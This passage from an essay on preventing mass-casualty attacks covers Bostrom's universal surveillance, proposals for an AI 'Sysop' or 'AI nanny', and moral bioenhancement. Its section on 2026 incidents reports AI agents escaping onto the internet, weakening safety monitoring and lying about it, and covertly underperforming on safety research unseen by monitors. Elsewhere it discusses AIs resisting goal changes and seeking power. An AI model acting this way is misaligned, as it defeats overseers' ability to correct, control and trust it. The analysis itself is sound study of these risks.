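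The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom also suggests that the software could send each suspicious recording, with the identity removed, to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and that the authorities would receive it only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigating.

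How well surveillance would prevent attacks depends on how long they take to prepare and how much the preparations look like innocent activity. Someone assembling a bomb from unusual parts might be easy to spot. But someone growing a deadly virus may make the same movements as someone growing a harmless one, and video from a camera worn around the neck would not show the difference.

### The cost

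Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. When he published this in 2019, monitoring the world's roughly 7.7 billion people would have cost about $1.08 trillion a year. That was about 1.2% of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion) but only 0.8% at purchasing-power parity (roughly $140 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, so his claim was correct only on the second measure. The world economy has since grown, and $140 per person now comes to just under 1% of GDP at market rates and about 0.5% at purchasing-power parity.

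Market exchange rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras and chips, which sell at similar prices everywhere, while purchasing-power parity is better for guards, whose wages vary by country. On either measure, the burden would be very uneven. In a country where annual output per person is $700, spending $140 per person would take a fifth of output, so richer countries would have to pay for much of the system.

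The budget of 38 cents per person per day would also pay for very little human monitoring. If officers earned $5 an hour and the whole budget went on their wages, they could watch each person for less than five minutes a day. Software would have to do nearly all the monitoring, and the number of officers needed would depend on how many mistakes it made.

Bostrom thinks that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime. Ordinary security cameras have had a much smaller effect. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza et al., 2019), a review of 40 years of research, found that cameras reduced crime by about 13%, with no significant effect on violent crime. But those cameras covered limited areas, and often nobody watched them live, so a system that followed everyone everywhere would probably prevent more crime.

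### False alarms

Would-be mass killers are so rare that even an excellent detector would mostly accuse innocent people. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotting an attack, or one in a million. A detector catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It catches 7,920 plotters, misses 80, and accuses about eight million innocent people. The chance that a flagged person really is a plotter is

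7,920 / (7,920 + 7,999,992) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. The table shows how the result changes with the quality of the detector.

| Plotters caught | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people accused | Plotters missed | Innocent people accused per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 80 million | 80 | 10,100 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 8 million | 80 | 1,010 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 800,000 | 80 | 101 |
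| 99.99% | 0.1% | 8 million | 1 | 1,000 |

Bostrom expects that after attackers destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To reach that ratio, a detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, ten times lower than in the example. Governments would still imprison 800,000 innocent people. He also mentions a milder policy under which people under weak suspicion would only lose access to the materials and equipment needed for an attack. That would be much easier to justify where the materials can be controlled.

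These figures assume that the detector checks each person once. If it checked everyone daily with the same error rate, it would flag eight million innocent people a day. If the errors fell at random, it would wrongly flag about 31% of the population at least once a year, since 1 − 0.999^365 ≈ 0.31. Sending each flagged recording to 100 citizens would require 800 million viewings a day, so everyone would have to judge a stranger about once every ten days. In practice, the detector would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as chemistry teachers, home brewers and farmers who store fertilizer.

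A defender of the system can reply that a false alarm would usually lead only to a question. Suppose that officers review the people flagged in the single check, clear 99% of the innocent ones, and mistakenly clear 1% of the plotters. About 80,000 innocent people and 7,841 plotters would remain under suspicion, or about ten innocent people for every plotter. That would be a great improvement, but only if the officers noticed things the software had missed, and a plotter with a good cover story might fool both.

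Civilization would probably survive if the 80 missed plotters each destroyed a city, but it might not survive even one with a sufficiently deadly pathogen. To reduce the expected number of missed plotters to 0.01, the system could miss no more than one in 800,000. Such a system might discourage some plotters, because even people who don't fear prison may see no point in an attack that is almost certain to fail. But a detector that sensitive would probably also raise many more false alarms.

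### Building it before the danger appears

Bostrom doubts there would be time to build a surveillance system after someone discovered a dangerous technology, although waiting until then would be less intrusive. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a paper and a blogger explaining within a week how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments might have only days or hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build.

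He also doubts that governments would act quickly even if they saw the danger. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

One compromise would be to build the system in advance but leave most of it switched off. Bostrom concedes that this could make oppression more likely, and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory home cameras that the police may turn on only with a warrant. The police might obey that rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would remain available to any later government that panicked or wanted to crush its opponents.

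The risk of abuse adds up over time. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone takes power and turns the system against the public, the chance that it happens within 50 years is about 39%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 5%. Nobody knows the real figure, but a system that has to run indefinitely needs safeguards that hardly ever fail.

Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", under which several independent parties would have to approve the system's operation and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. This is a reasonable argument for designing safeguards early, but a weaker one for installing the cameras, because a government that controlled all the independent parties could authorize its own use of the system.

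Governments that leave the system switched off might also have to rely on an untested detector in an emergency. Engineers could not measure its error rate properly until it was watching everyone, and they would have almost no recordings of real attackers to train it on.

### The country that refuses

Like other safeguards, preventive policing could fail if a single country stayed out. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if the country is well governed and refuses because its constitution protects privacy. If a country of 80 million people stayed out, and one in a million of them was a plotter, the system would miss another 80 plotters. Other plotters might move there to escape the system.

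Bostrom relies on strong global governance to bring such countries in. He says that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, a dominant superpower that could impose safeguards on everyone else in an emergency would be enough, even if it lacked full legitimacy. Such a superpower might force a democracy to monitor its citizens in their homes.

Using surveillance to tighten control over citizens might reduce the danger from individuals, but it could also make wars between states worse if there is no reliable way to settle international disputes. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with the power to tax, conscript and persuade their populations.

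### What governments might do with it

A government able to spot every plotter can use the same surveillance to find every protest organizer. Bostrom accepts that better social control could protect despots from rebellion. He replies that his argument supports only a power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns. But the cameras would record everything else too, and officials could extend the system to political opponents by changing what the software detects.

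Police have done something like this in Xinjiang, a region of western China that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. They used software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine information from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch examined the platform's police app in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that it treated habits such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door as suspicious. According to a leaked government document, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps for "education and training" and detained another 706 as criminal suspects.

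Those two groups make up two-thirds of the people flagged, so the assurance that a false alarm leads only to a question is only as reliable as the government that gives it. Chinese officials say that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since the end of 2016. Even if that is true and surveillance is the reason, the authorities also interned about a million people, by outside researchers' estimates, which is far more than could have been planning attacks.

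Democracies have stronger courts, but mass surveillance has not always served its stated purpose there either. After the September 11 attacks, the US National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls, though not what the callers said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reviewed the programme in 2014 and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Phone records reveal much less than constant video would, so this finding does not show that every surveillance system would fail.

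People may also censor themselves without any threat from the police. Bostrom worries that if everything is on the record, people will become "more guarded and blandly conventional". Some evidence supports this worry. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Reading these articles was legal, and few of their readers can have had anything to hide.

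Perfect enforcement could also prevent societies from correcting bad laws. In 1950, British law punished sex between men with prison. If the police had caught everyone who broke that law, the movement that later changed public opinion might never have formed. A global system would make this worse, because people could not learn from a country that did things differently. Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also suggests that less crime could lead to milder punishments and more trust between strangers. These benefits are plausible in a society that already treats its citizens well, but the people most at risk from surveillance usually live in societies that treat them badly.

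### AI and the surveillance of Americans

Governments have long been able to collect far more information than their staff could read. AI is removing that limit. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models Reddit users' comments and asked them to infer personal details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the model worked far faster and more cheaply than people. Models have improved greatly since then.

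The American government can buy much of the information instead of collecting it itself. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the head of Anthropic explains that it needs no warrant to buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

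He published the statement in February 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic was willing to let its models support lawful foreign intelligence. The Pentagon wanted to use the models "for all lawful purposes", which its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called a simple, common-sense request (Salcedo, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, 2026). Parnell also said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal (ClickOrlando, 2026).

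The Pentagon and Anthropic may have meant different things by surveillance. Tapping everyone's phone without a warrant would be illegal, but buying location records and having AI analyse them might not be. A promise to obey the law therefore wouldn't rule out the practice that worried Amodei, who argued that the law had not caught up with AI. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon planned to use Anthropic's models this way.

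The Pentagon also objected to a private company setting limits on military decisions. The objection is fair, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. But where the law has gaps, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few immediate obstacles to a new kind of surveillance. It is a weak obstacle, since the Pentagon also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

In October, after losing on appeal, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its challenge to the supply-chain label. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case concerns the government's power to exclude a supplier, so Anthropic could win without any change to the rules on buying Americans' data.

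### Letting everyone watch

The physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin, in *The Transparent Society* (1998), accepted that cameras would spread everywhere and thought the greatest danger was that too few people would be able to use them. The book's opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two cities with cameras on every lamp post. Only the police can see the pictures in the first city, while any citizen of the second can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. An officer in the second city arrests a shoplifter with great care because thousands of people may be watching.

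The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objects that information is worth more to people who already have power. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases and put you on a watch list, but seeing the officer's card gives you no comparable power. Schneier compares existing power to an exponent: if a citizen's is one and the police's is three, doubling everyone's information doubles its value to the citizen but multiplies its value to the police by eight. He therefore wants openness for governments and privacy for ordinary people. One of his examples is Erik Crespo, a teenage suspect who secretly recorded his interrogation. Prosecutors charged the detective with perjury for denying under oath that the interrogation took place.

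Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that powerful people have never let anyone stop them from watching, so privacy laws would mostly stop everyone else. He argued that citizens can make up for their weakness by pooling their influence in campaign groups and by setting powerful institutions against one another. He thought cases like Crespo's supported his view. Brin and his critic agree about filming the police, and disagree mainly about whether the public can stop the police from filming them.

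The public can also see an abuse and fail to end it. McCluskey, in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, notes that politicians openly reward campaign donors with favours such as limits on sugar imports. The cost to each voter is too small to change many votes. People would probably care more about the abuse of a surveillance system, but the majority might do nothing if the victims belonged to an unpopular minority.

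Mutual transparency is better suited to restraining the police than to stopping a mass killer. Brin's Christian Science Monitor essay *Snooping vs. privacy* describes how quickly cameras, nearly all of them private, helped the police catch the Boston Marathon bombers, but the bombs had already gone off. Homes are private in Brin's open city, so nobody would see a person preparing a pathogen in a spare room. If homes were open to public view, anyone watching could learn the method, and plotters could see the police coming for them.

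The operators of a surveillance system could adopt part of Brin's idea without these problems by keeping the recordings of suspects secret but publishing how many people they flagged, how many were innocent and what happened to them. Independent inspectors could watch the control room and investigate complaints. These measures would have exposed the detentions in Xinjiang within a week, but a government willing to carry out those detentions would very likely have kept the inspectors out.

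## Putting an automated system in charge of prevention

Much of the danger in universal surveillance comes from the people who would run it. Some writers have proposed having an AI detect and stop preparations for an attack without involving police or politicians, who could turn the system on their opponents. Like human-run surveillance, this would push s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, towards zero. But the AI itself would decide what to prevent in every country, and would have the power to prevent it.

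### The Sysop

The boldest version is in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design might become vastly more intelligent than people, perhaps very quickly. He wanted the first such AI to be "Friendly", meaning that it would benefit people and not harm them. It would then have to decide how much of the future to control. Yudkowsky thought it would probably become a "Sysop" (system operator), a single operating system underlying the whole Solar System and later all of human space. Everyone alive could choose between staying on Earth and becoming a mind that runs on a computer, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System.

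Yudkowsky's two arguments respond to *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which most people live as software in many independent communities called polises, all at peace. Yudkowsky doubted that the peace would last. If each new superintelligence founded a community with its own rules, most would be decent, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and would overrun everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. He compared this to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades appears. If each newcomer had a 5% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of meeting at least one would be 64% after 20 newcomers and 92% after 50. With a Sysop, humanity turns over only one card, so the risk stays at 5%, but if the Sysop is an aggressor, no other superintelligence can protect people from it.

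The other argument applies if defences are too good for any attacker to break through. The ruler of a polis could then create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could stop it. A Sysop would prevent this because every community would run on top of it, as programs run on top of a computer's operating system.

Yudkowsky admitted that either attack or defence might be stronger once technology had reached its limits, and the arguments together cover both cases. However, they support shared rules better than they support putting a single system in charge. A league of friendly superintelligences could inspect each newcomer and fight off aggressors together. To prevent torture, the league would need a right to inspect what its members' defences protect, but the members could still limit one another's power.

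Yudkowsky thought the Sysop could be almost invisible. People who disliked interference could do almost anything with the matter they owned. If they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error. He admitted this sounded like a child's fantasy, but used it to show that unlimited power need not mean constant meddling. This is more attractive than Bostrom's freedom tag because innocent people would never have to explain themselves to an officer. The Sysop would still have to observe everything to know when to refuse, and it would need some definition of an illegal operation.

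Yudkowsky wanted the AI, not its programmers, to decide whether there should be a Sysop. It would take on the role only if it predicted good results. If it found that no single entity can be trusted with power, or that relying on a single system is unsafe, it would leave humanity with several independent civilizations. The AI would therefore have to judge its own trustworthiness, and if its goals were subtly wrong, that judgment would be no more reliable than its other decisions.

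### The AI nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought nobody had any idea how to build a superintelligence that would reliably stay friendly. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he proposed a more modest system, an "AI nanny", to protect people while they worked on the problem. The nanny would be smarter than humans, perhaps by as much as humans are smarter than apes, but would not keep improving itself. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its designers would give it the goals in the table.

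| Built-in goal | A difficulty |
|---|---|
| Avoid changing its own goals | This preserves any mistake in them |
| Avoid rapidly changing its own intelligence | Someone else might build a smarter AI |
| Hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Someone has to make sure the successor is safe |
| Help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods | It would have a reason to intervene almost anywhere |
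| Prevent technologies that threaten its ability to pursue its other goals | Taken literally, these include tools for correcting it or switching it off |
| Avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew in advance | An unpopular minority gets little protection |
| Stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest it has misread its goals | It might misread this goal too |

Goertzel himself admitted the last difficulty and called the list a simplified sketch.

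His argument has five premises. He thinks that nobody can halt technological progress in practice, that progress lets people do more damage with less intelligence and money, and that humans will become less and less able to monitor technology and head off disasters. He also thinks a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely transform the world. His last premise, a value judgement, is that a permanent or very long halt to new technology would be undesirable, which is why the nanny has a time limit.

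Robin Hanson found no trend towards deadlier small groups, which casts some doubt on the claim about damage. The claim about monitoring is weaker than it looked in 2011, because AI has since made it much easier for governments to analyse what they collect. Even if all five premises are true, they do not rule out cheaper solutions, such as better defences against disease.

Goertzel said the 200-year figure was arbitrary. If nobody had solved safe superintelligence by then, he would consider launching the nanny again for another couple of centuries. If someone solved it after 20 years, humanity would have to wait another 180, which he thought bearable because the nanny would keep people alive and comfortable. He called the idea odious, but no more so than government, which people also accept because the alternative is worse.

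### Torres's supersingleton

Phil Torres, who studies global catastrophic risks, reached a similar conclusion from political philosophy. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued that people give up some of their freedom to the state in exchange for protection from each other. In *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (Nautilus, 2019), Torres argues that states will no longer be able to provide this protection if anyone anywhere can attack anyone else. Torres gives the example of a Californian who used malware to blackmail women and girls until the FBI caught him. He might have escaped punishment in a country that had neither the will nor the means to pursue such crimes.

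Bostrom and others respond to this danger by asking governments to watch people more closely. Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, objects that the same technologies are weakening governments' power to enforce any law, including laws about surveillance. Torres sees only one plausible solution, at least for now, which is a "supersingleton", a single world authority run by a friendly superintelligence under a new social contract. People could worry less about abuse of their data because no human would be in charge. In the Nautilus essay, Torres calls the proposal "fantastical" and acknowledges that defensive technology might stay ahead of attackers.

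The argument underestimates states. Governments often struggle to catch criminals abroad, but many can watch people within their borders more closely than ever, as China's surveillance in Xinjiang shows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that better surveillance could help identify bioterrorists and people plotting a coup. The timing is also a problem, because building and testing a superintelligence safely would take strong institutions, and a state too weak to stop a lone attacker would be poorly placed to supervise the work. The supersingleton would therefore have to be built before states collapse, even though their collapse is the reason given for needing it.

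### Whether power corrupts machines

People fear concentrated power because people have so often abused it. Yudkowsky thought evolution explains this abuse. Ancestors who exploited a powerful position tended to leave more descendants, so humans inherited the tendency. Since an AI would have no such ancestors, he concluded that a Friendly AI should acquire superintelligence and material power as fast as possible, but added that this depended entirely on the premise that only humans are corruptible by power. Goertzel agreed that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology and not intelligent systems in general.

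A machine can seek power without greed. A chess program does not become greedy on a faster computer, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that more resources and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any goal. An AI tasked with preventing pandemics could do it better with more sensors, more robots and nobody able to shut it down. If it pursued these things, its behaviour would look much like corruption.

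Goertzel replied that Omohundro's arguments are mainly about evolution and apply to AIs that compete with roughly equal rivals, whereas a nanny would have no equals. But Omohundro's main point is about what helps a system achieve a goal, and people could interfere with a nanny without being its equals. Goertzel also meant the nanny to keep its superior position for 200 years, so keeping power would be one of its goals from the start.

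The premise also depends on how engineers make the AI. Goertzel had in mind systems with goals that their designers wrote down explicitly. He conceded that the job might be harder if the AI closely copied the human brain and its designers only weakly understood how it worked. The leading models of 2026 are closer to that case. Companies train large neural networks on human writing and then reward them for doing well at tasks, and nobody can yet reliably identify a model's goals by inspecting the trained network. Human writing is full of ambition and deceit, and rewards can teach a model to finish a task by improper means, so developers can't assume that a model lacks human vices.

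### A single point of failure

A machine that ruled the world might have the wrong instructions even if it did not seek power, and it would carry them out everywhere. If a government gives its police a bad order, by contrast, some officers ignore it, courts may overturn it, and other countries do not have to follow it.

By 2004 Yudkowsky had become much more worried about this. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines writing down everything people care about as a sum,

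U = U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅

where each term might stand for something like safety, liberty or friendship. Programmers who try to list humanity's values might manage rough versions of the first ten. The AI would then maximize those ten and give no weight to the other 235. If liberty were missing from the list, the AI would give up any amount of it for the slightest gain in safety. An AI whose only goal was to minimize deaths from attacks could do very well by locking everyone in separate rooms. If its designers noticed this and added liberty, 234 terms would still be missing.

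Yudkowsky thought such an overprotective AI was one of the less bad failures, because a designer careless enough to rely on a short list would probably make worse mistakes. For example, an AI that learned to make people smile might fill the Solar System with tiny smiley faces and no longer need people. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he rejects any AI that values a collection of things its programmers think are good ideas, and calls this objection "the first thing, the last thing, and the middle thing" he says about Friendly AI.

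A mistake in the AI's goal might be impossible to correct afterwards. An AI that judges every action by how well it serves its current goal would block even a sensible change to that goal, because the changed AI would work toward something else, which would serve the current goal badly. Goertzel's AI nanny would also have a rule against changing its goals, with its openness to suggestions as the only exception.

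Any official who can correct an automated prevention system can also take it over. If each of ten officials can change the AI's goals alone, an attacker has to bribe, threaten or impersonate only one of them. If nobody can change the goals, nobody can capture the system that way, but any original error is permanent. Requiring several independent parties to agree, as Bostrom suggests for surveillance, would make capture harder but urgent corrections slower.

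Someone could take control of the system while it is being built. One critic asked Goertzel whether the developers might secretly program the nanny to obey them alone. He answered that this would be dangerous for them, because other people might suspect it and torture them for the password. He also said that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk. The threat of torture would not deter a government that could protect its engineers, and a project open enough for outsiders to check might also be easy to copy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) warns that even an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators within the country as well as protect it from foreign ones.

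Yudkowsky's rule was that the programmers of a superintelligence deserve no larger vote than anyone else. To test a design, he asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would not want them to build their own principles into it, so he thought he should not build in his. This is a good test of fairness, but it restrains only builders who choose to apply it.

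Finally, nobody outside the system would be left to repair the damage, as foreign armies have occasionally done by overthrowing a brutal government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a world government that had no competitors and used AI to entrench its constitution could last for an extremely long time. When asked what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the nanny took over, Goertzel offered no remedy.

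He argued that critics should compare the nanny with the alternatives and not with perfect safety. A rough calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose that without a nanny there is a 1% chance each year of a devastating attack, so that the chance of at least one in 200 years is 87%. Suppose that a nanny has a 20% chance of being faulty from the start, and if it is sound, a 0.1% chance each year of failing irreversibly. The chance that it fails within 200 years is

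1 − 0.8 × 0.999^200 ≈ 0.35

or 35%, which is much better. But if the yearly chance of a devastating attack is really 0.1%, the world without a nanny has only an 18% chance of suffering one, and building the nanny nearly doubles the risk. Nobody knows any of these numbers. The two kinds of disaster also differ in size, since people could rebuild after an attack that killed 15% of humanity but might never escape a faulty nanny.

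### Whether a nanny would be easier to build

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, objected that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that a fully friendly AI would. A nanny needs goals that match what people want, has to interpret them sensibly in situations nobody foresaw, and must not deceive its less intelligent overseers. It avoids only the problem of keeping the same goals while repeatedly redesigning itself.

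Goertzel thought keeping a goal stable through self-improvement was the hardest task, and said it raised "very thorny" philosophical and technical problems. In 2004, Yudkowsky had called it relatively straightforward in theory, and thought it much harder to define a goal that would not lead the system to wipe out humanity. If he was right, the nanny avoids only the easier problem. Nobody has solved either, so the ranking is still a matter of judgement. AI companies' models already misbehave without redesigning themselves, which gives Muehlhauser and Salamon some support.

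A weaker nanny might be safer. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, describe four levels, mainly with the aim of stopping people from building dangerous AI:

- a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban
- a large international system that relies on stored knowledge more than on flexible reasoning
- a network of narrow AI programs that act as police
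- Goertzel's full nanny

Turchin and colleagues think the full nanny would be as hard to control as any other superintelligence, but hope that a less capable system could control dangerous research while remaining under human control. Whether such a system is possible depends on the threat. Ordinary software can check DNA orders for a known virus, but recognizing a new kind of weapon from a few odd purchases might take a very capable system.

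Goertzel accepted that putting the nanny in power would require either close cooperation between the most powerful governments or a single group installing it without asking anyone else. He expected cooperation to become easier as leaders came to understand the risks. Turchin and colleagues doubt that a world government will appear peacefully under present conditions, and they consider installation by a single group dangerous in itself. If a country learned that a rival was about to switch on an AI designed to control everyone, it might attack first, even with nuclear weapons.

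### What AI agents did in 2026

For most of this debate, nobody had an AI that could act on its own for long. Companies now run large numbers of AI agents that use computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In 2026, several developers disclosed serious misbehaviour by their agents. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, that agents inside OpenAI escaped onto the internet and broke into other companies' systems in July. They campaign against superintelligence and describe the events dramatically, but the companies have confirmed many such incidents. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its agents, Fortune reported.

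Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In these four cases, it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

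Two other disclosures bear more directly on whether an AI could handle prevention. In October, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, one of which falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might have been harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News. The next month, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), the company reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research without saying so. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

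In most of these incidents, the AI seems to have pursued its task too hard, and none shows that an AI wants to rule the world. Pursuing a task too hard is still close to the failure Omohundro described, in which a system gains access or removes an obstacle because doing so helps it finish its task. A model that quietly does less because it disapproves of its instructions raises a different worry, which is that a preventive system might respond the same way to an order to stand down.

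We cannot tell from the disclosures how often agents misbehave, because the companies have not said how many tasks went well. People use these models billions of times, and a failure rate too low to trouble most customers could still be disastrous in a system with power over everyone. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, told Democracy Now! in *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026) that we should expect such incidents given how little developers understand their models. Developers may fix these particular faults, but a world-governing AI would have to be free of such faults before it took charge, because people might not get a chance to fix it later.

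### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky has moved a long way from the Sysop, an idea he presented around 2001, according to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who remembers hearing him. By 2004 he no longer wanted to predict what a friendly superintelligence would build. He proposed that it should first work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and act only where those wishes agreed. The programmers could appoint a "Last Judge" who could look at the expected result and either approve it or switch the AI off, but not adjust it. He conceded that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after this reflection, they might vote to disenfranchise the rest. He saw no way to rule that out without the programmers taking over the world themselves.

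He later doubted that anyone would build such an AI correctly in time. In *AGI Ruin*, which his institute published in 2022 under its newer name, MIRI, he wrote that people might solve the problems with 100 years and unlimited retries. But he thought that developers would have to succeed on the first critical try. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* explains the smaller role he still saw for a powerful AI, a "pivotal act" that would stop anyone from building further dangerous AIs. This role includes only the first of the Sysop's tasks.

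In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he now calls for an international ban on superintelligence. He thinks that anyone who tries to build a friendly superintelligence with present methods will get something else, so prevention has to stay with governments, which the Sysop was meant to replace. He has not concluded that a friendly superintelligence would govern badly.

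### The automated gatekeepers in use

Automated systems already prevent some dangerous acts, but in much narrower roles. DNA companies that screen their orders use software for the first check. If it finds a close match to a known dangerous organism or toxin, a specialist reviews the order, may ask the customer what it is for, and decides whether to fill it. Some alarms are false because harmless organisms share many sequences with harmful ones. The software is also much better at recognizing known dangers than new ones.

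AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, and many add separate programs that check the request and the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported that such checks cut the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. The checks raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points. These are good results for a filter, but a 4.4% success rate is still high if one successful attempt is enough to enable mass harm.

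*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an "existential safety system" that falls between these filters and a nanny. It might track the spread of the ability to make destructive technology and warn human authorities, or help shut down automated systems that had become dangerous. It could combine people and software, and would still give whoever controlled it a great deal of influence.

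| | What it can do | How far it reaches | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Block any act it judges harmful | Everywhere | Nobody, unless the Sysop allows it |
| AI nanny | Watch people and stop dangerous technology | The whole Earth, for up to 200 years | People can persuade it but not compel it |
| Existential safety system that only gives warnings | Alert human authorities | One kind of danger | The authorities |
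| Safeguards on an AI model | Refuse a request | Users of that model | The company |
| DNA screening | Hold an order for review | Customers of that company | The company's staff |

A DNA company's screening software can block an order, but it cannot search a house or arrest anyone, and the company's staff can overrule it the same day. If it wrongly blocks a vaccine researcher's order, the researcher can complain or use another supplier. An attacker can also look for a supplier that does not screen orders. Governments could close that gap by requiring every company in the world to use the same screening software, but one mistake in the software would then affect every order.

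## Changing people's moral dispositions

Moral enhancement would change what people want, so that fewer of them plan an attack. DNA-screening software, by contrast, can delay an order for a virus, but the customer may still want it. Moral enhancement would lower p, the chance that any one capable person attacks, without taking the technology away from anyone. Parents, schools and religions have long tried to do something like this. The newer proposal is moral bioenhancement, which would use drugs, genetic changes or brain stimulation.

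### Persson and Savulescu's argument

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for moral bioenhancement in 2008 and expanded it in a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. They start from the claim that doing great harm is much easier than doing equally great good. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they give the example of a driver who could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd but may never get the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly every card in place, so removing one can bring it down.

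Their most persistent critic, the philosopher John Harris, called this claim "manifestly absurd", arguing that a permanent measure such as a smallpox vaccine probably saves at least as many lives as the disease had taken. Persson and Savulescu replied that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign covering every country, while people who released the virus in the world's major airports could start a global epidemic much faster. Harris is right about how much good humanity can do over time, but the danger from small groups depends on what a few people can do quickly.

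Morality evolved to help small groups cooperate, as Sotala explains in *Book review* (2012), and people who gladly make sacrifices for those they know do much less for strangers. As science advances, more people gain access to deadlier tools. Cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs, implants or genetic changes that make people more intelligent, would speed this up. Persson and Savulescu fear "Ultimate Harm", an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They think education has improved people's morals far too slowly since Confucius and Socrates, so they consider it urgent to look for biological means as well.

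They regard altruism and a sense of justice as the core moral dispositions and think both are partly biological. They cite similarities between identical twins, and evidence that women are on average more empathetic than men and commit fewer murders. One of their suggestions is to make men in general more like women in these respects. They admit that the techniques are not imminent and might come too late. They don't want to halt cognitive enhancement, because scientists may need it to find moral enhancers in time. This is a gamble, since more intelligent scientists could raise N, the number of people able to attack, long before anyone lowered p.

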